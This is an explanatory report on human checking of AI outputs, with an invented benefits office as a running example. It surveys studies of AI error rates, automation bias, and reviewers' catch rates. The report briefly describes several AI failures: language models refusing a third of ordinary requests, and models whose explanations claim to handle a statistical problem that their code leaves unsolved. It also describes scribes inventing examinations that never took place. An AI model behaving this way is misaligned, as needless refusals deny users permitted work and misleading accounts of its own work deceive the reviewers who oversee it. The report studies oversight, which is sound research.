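# Human checking of AI outputs and responsibility for the final result

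## What is checked, who takes part, and why AI outputs need checking

Human checking of AI outputs means that a person examines what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced, and corrects or rejects it where necessary, before anyone acts on it. Doctors check clinical notes that software has drafted from recorded consultations, programmers check generated code, and lawyers check generated court filings. Checking is needed because systems that learn from data are usually right but sometimes wrong, and their wrong outputs tend to look much like their right ones. Many organisations therefore require a person's approval before an output is used, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. How much safety the approval adds depends on what the person can examine, because some errors are obvious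 to anyone with the case file but others can't be detected even by careful reading.

### The parties and an invented benefits office

Four parties take part. The *developer* builds and supplies the system, and the *operator* is the organisation that puts it to use. The *user* works with the system and its outputs. The *reviewer* checks an output, corrects it if necessary and settles the *final result*, which is the decision, document or action that takes effect. The user and reviewer are often the same person. An *output* is anything the system delivers, such as a risk score, recommendation, text, piece of code or proposed action. A *sign-off* is the reviewer's recorded approval of a final result, and an *override* is the reviewer's decision to change or reject an output.

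This report uses "operator" more narrowly than the EU's AI Act, which calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer", and keeps "operator" as a collective term. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, lists six kinds of operator: provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. Under the Act, a software company and the hospital that buys from it are both operators; in this report, only the hospital is. Individual people hardly figure in the Act's categories. RTR's *Actors*, an overview from the Austrian regulator, notes that "users" and "affected persons" do not count among the Act's actors. Reviewers are covered through the deployer's duties. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at the German research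 centre Schloss Dagstuhl, includes a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who explains that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who may be its own employees or outsiders.

A benefits office serves as a recurring example in this report. It has bought a system that reads each claim with its supporting documents, compares them with other records and drafts a decision. A caseworker reads the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it. This arrangement is fairly realistic, since datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes almost the same one as its example of a process in which a person decides every case. All figures for the office are invented. The system drafts 10,000 decisions a month and 4% of them are wrong, which makes 400 wrong drafts and 9,600 correct ones, with nothing to show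 which are which. The office is the operator, and the caseworker is both user and reviewer. The claimant has no part in the check, though he or she may know things that are not in any file.

Two rates describe what the caseworkers achieve. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong drafts that they put right, and the *false correction rate* is the share of correct drafts that they make wrong. If *e* is the share of wrong outputs, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false correction rate, the share of wrong final results is

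*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If the caseworkers fix 75% of the wrong drafts and introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones, 100 of the original 400 errors remain and 96 are added. The total is 196, less than half the original number. If they instead introduce errors into 4% of the correct drafts, they add 384 errors, for a total of 484, and the office would have done better to send the drafts out unread. Correct drafts far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small rate of mistaken corrections adds many errors.

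### Before use, during operation and afterwards

In this office, no decision takes effect until the caseworker has approved it. Other arrangements let the system act first. In live supervision, a person watches the system as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. For example, datos.gob.es describes a bank whose system blocks suspicious transactions automatically, while an analyst can review and reverse the block. In a later audit, someone examines results that have already taken effect, often many at once. Approval before use is usually called human "in the loop", and live supervision is called human "on the loop". The people "in command" decide what the system is for and how much risk is acceptable, and can suspend it. Lauber-Rönsberg also lists human examination of an output after the affected person has contested it.

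A check before use can stop a wrong decision from reaching anyone, but a person has to spend time on every output. Live supervision suits volumes too large for anyone to read, but some wrong actions will go through before anyone reacts. An audit comes too late to prevent errors in the cases it covers, but it can examine thousands of cases together, which is the only way to detect certain errors.

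A person can also decide first and have an AI check the decision. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) is a simulation study of this arrangement for food benefits in the United States. After the caseworker decides, a language model looks for contradictions between the documents, the caseworker's entries and the calculations, and flags suspected errors. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and either dismisses it or sends the case back for correction. The reviewer sees only what the model flags, so an error the model misses gets no second look. In the simulation, human review leads to the correction of 80% of the real errors under review, but this rate is an assumption, not a measurement of how reviewers perform.

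### What counts as successful oversight

"Oversight" covers all of these arrangements, but the word has long lacked a settled meaning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, proposes defining it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people *monitor* the system's operation and output, and *intervene* when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because the activity must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not providing oversight; somebody has to assign the task and train the people who do it.

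Monitoring and intervention can each fail separately. To monitor, a person needs access to the relevant information and has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and will to act, and an action that addresses the risk must still be available. A caseworker who sees that a draft is wrong but has no permission to change it can only monitor. If she has permission but cannot see the case file, she will not know when the draft needs changing.

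Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. In *handover*, the easiest, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. For example, the office's system stops at a claim in a language it cannot process, and a caseworker decides the claim from scratch. *Error detection* is harder because the system delivers a faulty draft without warning, and the caseworker has to notice it and decide whether to override it. The hardest level is *synergy*, in which person and system together perform better than either could alone. Suppose caseworkers without the system get 6% of claims wrong and the system alone gets 4% wrong. Synergy then requires an error rate below 4%. In the arithmetic above, the caseworkers caught three-quarters of the wrong drafts both times, but only the case with 196 wrong results in 10,000 meets that test. The case with 484 is worse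 than the system alone, so an office can be good at detecting errors and still produce worse decisions than its software.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. A radiologist who corrects a generated report for one patient works in the real-time layer, so this layer includes approval before use as well as live supervision. A designer who tracks the system's performance over many cases, and retrains it when necessary, works in the systemic layer. A compliance officer who enforces legal and contractual duties works in the compliance layer. One person may fill several of these roles.

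The framework draws on earlier research and discussion among specialists from several disciplines, not on a trial. Gaube and colleagues applied their documentation template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, this revealed that the division of responsibility between two appointed overseers might be unclear. That is useful to know beforehand, but it does not show that organisations that adopt the framework end up with fewer errors.

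### Why systems that learn from data make mistakes

The developer of such a system collects past examples instead of writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. The system then extends the pattern in the examples to new cases, whether or not it holds there. Even where the pattern does hold, it may hold only on average. Suppose that 96 of every 100 claimants whose records look a certain way are entitled to the benefit. "Entitled" is then the best available answer for all 100, but it is wrong for four of them. These errors occur without any malfunction, because the record lacks whatever separates the four from the rest.

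Language models, the systems behind current text and code generators, use the preceding text to calculate the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) gives this account in its background section and describes the main obstacle to scientific use as "hallucination", meaning plausible text that is factually false or inconsistent with itself. Developers can make false statements rarer, but models produce true and false sentences by the same calculation, and both can be equally fluent.

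Some errors are obvious, such as a date of birth in the future, but many are not, and running the system again does not always reveal them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, the model Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer in 7 of 68 scenarios. The researchers ran each of those seven another ten times, and none of the 70 answers was correct. Repetition exposes errors that come and go, but these occurred every time. All the failures in the March tests were refusals of people who met the conditions. A caseworker who reads such a refusal finds legal-sounding reasoning that does not follow the structure of the rule.

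These results call for caution because Simpson and colleagues write for Aethis, a company developing a rule engine as an alternative to language models, and the 68 scenarios concern an invented statute on spacecraft certification. By April, most of the failures had also disappeared, although the model name had not changed, and the error rate on the scenarios had fallen from 10% to 1.5%. An operator that had measured the system in March would have had no notice of this change and no assurance that the next unannounced one would also reduce errors.

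### How often current systems are wrong

The most detailed count from 2026 is of errors by AI scribes, programs that turn a medical consultation into a draft clinical note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. The consultations were recordings from British general practice with real clinicians and actors as patients, American outpatient encounters, and some scenarios the researchers wrote. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of two models reviewed 5,898 candidates, with instructions to refute each one if that was at all defensible. The panel did not refute 618 of them. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Two clinicians, one of them an author, rechecked small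 blind samples and upheld 20 of 21 findings in one and 12 of 12 in another.

Part of the figure reflects the way the researchers ran the products. The scribes received no patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply identity and date; without invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. The counting itself is a much larger source of uncertainty. When Fox and colleagues kept the reviewing model and the evidence fixed and replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of candidates that counted as errors rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample had an error, depending on the standard. So "one note in three" is a figure under one strict standard, and a buyer who compares it with a rate from elsewhere had better ask how the other party counted. (The lead author gives an address at a company, Composo. The study covers none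 of its authors' own products, and all 618 findings are public.)

Doctors' own notes contain errors too. One manufacturer's comparison, which Fox and colleagues cite, found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), a news item about a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reports that the AI notes were of lower quality throughout and especially weak in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. According to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, the Auditor General of Ontario found at least one error from each of 20 scribe systems on the province's approved list. Physicians objected that the tests dated from 2024. They also objected that the auditor had ignored their duty to review the notes, an argument that relies entirely on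 the signing doctor to catch errors.

Measured rates are lower for code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often five models name software packages (ready-made components that programs load) that do not exist. The share of invented names ran from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, and the best model of 2024 had already reached 3.59%. None of the five is its maker's strongest model today. The unit matters here too. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of the five per generated answer, 2.15%, largely because it refused almost a third of the requests.

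On some tasks, current models make few errors. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark of questions about stroke care, four models in the June 2026 round, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, made no hallucinations or critical mistakes, whereas OpenAI's o3 made nine hallucinations in October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged for such errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on these selected conversations do not represent normal use, for which it gives no rate. An operator cannot infer its own error rate from any of these figures. The benefits office would have to measure its system on its own claims, using a written rule.

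### Five kinds of error and who can see them

What a person needs to detect an error depends on the kind of error, which also affects who can fairly take the blame. Invented facts are the errors a reviewer is best placed to catch. Two of the three scribes in the study by Fox and colleagues wrote up physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone. In one recording, the clinician says that an examination would normally follow but is impossible here, yet the note still includes an examination section describing the rash. In law, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites hallucinations in court filings by prominent firms as late as April 2026. In the benefits office, a draft might cite a letter in which an employer confirms a dismissal. If no such letter exists, a caseworker can discover this by looking for it in the file, but not by reading the draft, however closely,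 because nothing in the sentence about the letter shows that it is false. The check works only if somebody traces each important statement to its source, which takes time.

Missing facts are harder to catch, since nothing in the text shows that they are missing. Sometimes the system never had the fact. For example, a claimant phones to say that a child has moved back in, but the call is recorded in a separate log, so the draft describes the old household. At other times the system had the fact but left it out. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of the scribes' notes. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace the themes of a case over time but could not correctly pick out the case notes relevant to the family's goals, and that they did worse as cases grew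 more complex. A reviewer can spot a missing fact only if they know the file or have spoken to the claimant. If the fact is in no record, only the claimant can supply it, and that may not happen until an appeal.

A third source of error is data unlike the training data. Suppose a large employer in the district closes and pays its staff an unusual form of severance, which the system counts as regular income. The office's error rate rises from 4% to 7%, or from 400 wrong drafts a month to 700. A caseworker who handles 20 drafts a day now gets an average of 1.4 wrong ones instead of 0.8, and she does not notice all of them. She may remark that a particular payslip looks odd, but she cannot tell from her own cases that errors have nearly doubled. Somebody who follows corrections, appeals and error counts across all caseworkers can see it within weeks. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign monitoring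 for such *drift*, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, to the systemic layer. The system can also change while the cases stay the same, as the fall from 10% to 1.5% in Simpson's scenarios shows. Staff can detect this by repeatedly running a fixed set of test cases.

An average can also hide unequal error rates between groups. Suppose 8,000 of the office's monthly drafts concern people born in the country, with 3% wrong, and 2,000 concern people born abroad, with 8% wrong. That gives 240 and 160 errors, the same total of 400 as before, and the overall rate of 4% is accurate but doesn't show the difference. Each of the 160 looks like an ordinary slip to the caseworker who finds it. The pattern is visible only when the results of many cases are sorted by group, which an office cannot do if it does not record where claimants were born. Even good aggregate data may not help. *When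 Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely deployed healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their need of care. Its cost predictions seemed well calibrated for both Black and White patients. Yet at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker, because spending did not reflect need equally in both groups.

The developers of that algorithm chose the wrong target, the quantity a model is trained to predict. This kind of error is especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because each output may be an accurate prediction of the wrong quantity. Zhang and Coston study a version that arises whenever past decisions have affected the recorded outcomes. For example, a child welfare agency wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody intervenes, but its records include many children who did well because somebody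 intervened. The agency needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention given what it knows about the child. A model fitted to all the records instead estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under the agency's past practice. Such a model can rate the children who would benefit most from help as low-risk. One remedy is to train only on the cases without intervention. This is valid if the recorded features capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if children of every type had some chance of getting no intervention.

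Developers increasingly have language models write such code, so Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to do so. When the request gave no hint, none of the six models in the first round dealt with the problem in the child welfare or healthcare settings. Among five newer models, 23% of the child welfare responses and 2% of the healthcare responses did. In the employment setting, the rates were higher, at 20% for the first six models and 78% for the newer five. Requests that spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure raised the rate to between 99% and 100%. In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not solve it, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would have been wrongly reassured. People also tend to accept automated suggestions too readily (automation bias). Zhang and Coston cite an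 Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

The benefits office's likely mistake is to train the system on caseworkers' past decisions, when the aim is to predict what the law entitles people to. If the office has misread a rule for years, the drafts will repeat the misreading, and caseworkers will sign them because they match their own practice. The measured error rate will be low because the office measures it against the same past decisions. Someone has to check that the system is trained to predict what it is meant to predict. The developer and the operator's management can do this before the system goes into use. If they do not, the mistake may go unnoticed until a court finds it or an adviser notices that claimants keep winning the same appeal.

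### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and people learn to handle unusual faults only through practice and feedback. Bainbridge also cites research on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And when they do have to take over, something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Some of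 this does not apply to a benefits office, because a chemical process keeps changing while the operator thinks and a draft decision does not. But caseworkers need practice too. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Similarly, caseworkers who have decided thousands of claims themselves can use that experience to judge a draft, but their successors may only ever have read drafts and will have to acquire it in some other way.

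## How often people catch AI errors

Most experiments on people who work with AI measure the quality of the final results, and only some count the errors that people catch. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gathered 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, code or images. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. If the benefits office resembled the average experiment, caseworkers who used the system would have an error rate between the 6% assumed for caseworkers alone and the system's 4%.

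### People with AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro and colleagues express these differences as *Hedges' g*, which puts results from different tests on a common scale:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two groups' average scores, *s* is the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only for small samples. If *s* is 10 points on a test, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. People with AI outperformed people alone by *g* = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), or about 5 points on such a test. They scored about 3.5 points lower than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

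The second figure is less reliable because only 171 of the measurements, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20. The first figure may be too high because smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The experiments also differ so much in tasks, participants and systems that an average predicts little about any particular workplace. AI agents searched for and read the papers and extracted the data for the analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

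The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which covered 370 measurements and mostly older, non-generative systems, found much the same pattern (0.64 and −0.23), so the shortfall occurs across more than one generation of technology. It also depends on who is better at the task. People gained a lot from AI when it outperformed them, but not when they outperformed it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory because the experiments differ in many other ways.

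In a trial from late 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could consult GPT-4 along with their usual reference works, and half had only the reference works. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 4 points worse and 8 points better. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%. The physicians who used it therefore gained little or nothing from a model that outscored them. They must often have failed to get good answers from it or to accept them, whereas the usual concern about people who check AI outputs is that they accept bad answers. The trial did not test the reasons, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation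 or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The result also does not hold for every task. In another trial, summarised by NEJM Clinician, 92 physicians worked on five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers usually measure how often people catch AI errors by planting the errors, so that they know which outputs are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

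| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. All three groups also departed from correct suggestions about one time in five, so they were not simply copying the AI. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not compare these ratings with readings made without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been so difficult that many radiologists would have misjudged them without AI too.

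Sánchez describes a smaller experiment that does include this comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the system had failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The drop is large, although the experiment was small and its designers deliberately chose many cases that the system got wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes *omission errors* like these, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from *commission errors*, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation. A caseworker commits an omission error if she overlooks a child in the household because the draft does not mention one.

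Physicians trained to use language models still diagnosed less accurately when the recommendations they were offered contained errors, in a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues. The 44 participants, recruited in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, they each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice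 diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Zwaan and colleagues object that this result shows the effect of wrong information, not a bias peculiar to automation. The design leaves that possibility open. Both groups received AI advice and neither worked without it, so the 14 points combine the help that good advice gave one group with the harm that bad advice did to the other. No group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, either. Sánchez cites a different experiment in which researchers attributed identical wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert, and physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. Nor can the trial by Qazi and colleagues show that the training was useless, since every participant had received it.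 For a patient with the wrong diagnosis, the source of the bad advice makes no difference. It does matter for the choice of remedy, because a warning about the limits of AI may achieve little if people are just as ready to follow a mistaken colleague. (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a further trial, with 72 physicians, of one possible remedy.)

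Catch rates are not obviously higher outside medicine. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of language models that assess teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 51% of false positives (things the system should not have reported) and 40% of false negatives (things it failed to report). They also disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs. They seldom revised their own ratings in response to the system, doing so for 17% of ratings when its output was correct and 21% when it contained a planted error.

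### Reviewers and a discriminatory system

In all these experiments, each wrong output was an error about one case. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would correct a system that consistently favours one group of people. The applicants were played by 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. In one task they added up numbers for five minutes, and in another they received a sum of money and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well on each task. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Both generic models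 strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose the better applicant in each of 12 pairs. They assigned 460 to work without AI, 474 to use a fair model and 477 to use a generic one. The interface showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite this warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their review did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. Italian and German participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair model's recommendations to suit this preference.

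In an earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024), a team at the Joint Research Centre, reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts can be true, because people can follow two systems equally often without following either very often. The professionals failed by not treating the fair and the discriminatory system differently.

The payment scheme may be part of the reason. Professionals earned more if the applicant they had chosen performed well, and the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' validation (91% against 85%), so the scheme rewarded following the generic model. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI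 interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends technical and organisational measures in addition to individual review.

### What officials and clinicians do at work

Experiments with volunteers don't establish how people behave when the decisions are real. The best-known field figure comes from VioGén, the system Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a woman will suffer further violence from a partner or ex-partner. Officers can change the score if the evidence warrants it, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The Star (2024). The figure may be old, because AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021, also gives 95% and concludes that the decision is in effect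 left to the algorithm.

That conclusion goes too far on this evidence. Perfect caseworkers in the benefits office would accept 96% of the drafts, because 96% are correct. Caseworkers who overrode 5% at random would accept 95%, but would catch only about 20 of the 400 wrong ones. To tell good checking from bad, one has to know which outputs were wrong. Some evidence of this exists for VioGén. The Star reports that 14% of the women with a "low" score, and about 8% of those with a "negligible" one, reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the victims had one of these two scores. Some women at low risk will still be harmed, so not every such case is an error, and a review of killings includes only the worst outcomes. The figures suggest that some women needed more protection than their score implied, but they do not show how often the officers had evidence that should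 have led them to raise the score.

*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of automated electrocardiogram readings in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

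De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case in which people did correct a faulty system. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each referral from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm. The staff decide whether to investigate, but if the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, they need a supervisor's approval not to. The county later discovered that queries to the live database had returned zeros for some of the information about families, so the tool had displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval.

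They could do this without knowing about the fault, probably because they had the content of the call and could look up the family's records. If the tool had counted a family's earlier contacts with the authorities as zero, a worker with those records open could see that the score was too low. Many of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so this was not a severe test, but it shows that experienced staff with their own evidence and the freedom to disagree can catch errors that nobody has pointed out to them.

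Corrections can also be one-sided, so a reviewer who overrides more often is not necessarily a better one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Other work cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that judges who used risk scores overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

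### Why people miss errors

In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and users were about as aware of this as non-users. Lack of awareness is therefore not the main reason people miss errors. Someone who knows that the system makes mistakes still has to find out which outputs are wrong.

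In the benefits office, a caseworker reads 25 drafts on average for every wrong one, so most of her checking finds no errors. If caseworkers doubted 44% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the correct ones, the rates from EduPanel, then over 10,000 drafts they would doubt 176 wrong ones and 960 correct ones. Fewer than one doubt in six would be justified. Each time a caseworker investigates a doubt and finds that the draft was right, she has a little more reason to trust the next one. This trust is sensible when the system is nearly always right, but it also lets the remaining errors through.

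Checking also takes time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on automated advice. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking might explain why AI helps doctors more with some tasks than with others. A radiologist can check a spot that a system marks on a mammogram by looking at it, but a physician can properly check a proposed diagnosis for a complicated case only by going through much of the reasoning needed to diagnose it from scratch. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the contrast between the successful screening trials and the results of Goh and colleagues. A caseworker can compare an amount in the draft with a payslip in seconds, but to check whether the draft has overlooked an exception, she may have to decide the whole claim herself.

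Errors are harder to catch in long records of what a system has done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. When shown every step in detail, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

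People can also lose the skill that checking requires, as Bainbridge feared. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centres introduced AI that flags growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop, since the study was not randomized. Sánchez has so far found no other direct evidence of this kind.

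Some people make the opposite error, called *algorithm aversion*. They tend to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that people rely on a system less when they see it repeat the same mistake. In the benefits office, caseworkers who keep finding the same error might begin to distrust correct drafts, which would raise the false correction rate.

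### What experiments with planted errors cannot show

Participants in these experiments see far more errors than reviewers usually do at work. In the second set of mammograms, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the cases for one group, and about a quarter of the expert ratings in EduPanel concerned planted errors. By comparison, the error rate in the benefits office is 4%. People who see errors often may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would at work. But participants also know that no patient or claimant will suffer if they are careless, and the radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, both of which may lower the catch rate. Catch rates in experiments could therefore be higher or lower than those at work.

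Even if the rates carried over exactly, the benefit of the check would still depend on how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose reviewers perform at the EduPanel rates and every disagreement changes the final result. If 2,500 of 10,000 drafts are wrong, reviewers miss 1,400 of these errors and spoil 750 correct drafts, so the number of wrong results falls from 2,500 to 2,150. If only 400 drafts are wrong, reviewers miss 224 errors and spoil 960 correct drafts, so the number of wrong results rises from 400 to 1,184. The figure of 1,184 is too pessimistic, because real caseworkers would reread many of the drafts they doubted before changing them. Even so, a catch rate alone is not enough to show whether a check does more good than harm.

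Experiments on wrong advice also don't measure how much the same system helps when it is right. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to mammography screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists in this trial may well have followed some wrong suggestions, as those in the laboratory did, but the overall result was still better than without AI, at least for this system and this programme.

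Researchers can count real errors instead of planting them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. The agents often found errors before the person could, so these shares are not catch rates in the usual sense. The agents diagnosed many problems from code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense. However, a count of real errors includes only those that somebody eventually found. The benefits office has the same difficulty, because its records show which drafts the caseworkers changed but not how many wrong ones they signed.

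## Deciding which outputs a person must check

An operator can have people check every output before use, only the outputs that a stated rule picks out (*routing*), a random sample, or none at all. The sensible choice depends on how often the system is wrong, how well reviewers correct its errors, what a check costs and how much harm an error does. Suppose a check at the benefits office costs 4 euros in staff time, and caseworkers correct 60% of the wrong drafts but introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones. The 60% is a higher catch rate than the radiologists or the teaching experts achieved in the experiments with planted errors.

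### When a check is worth its cost

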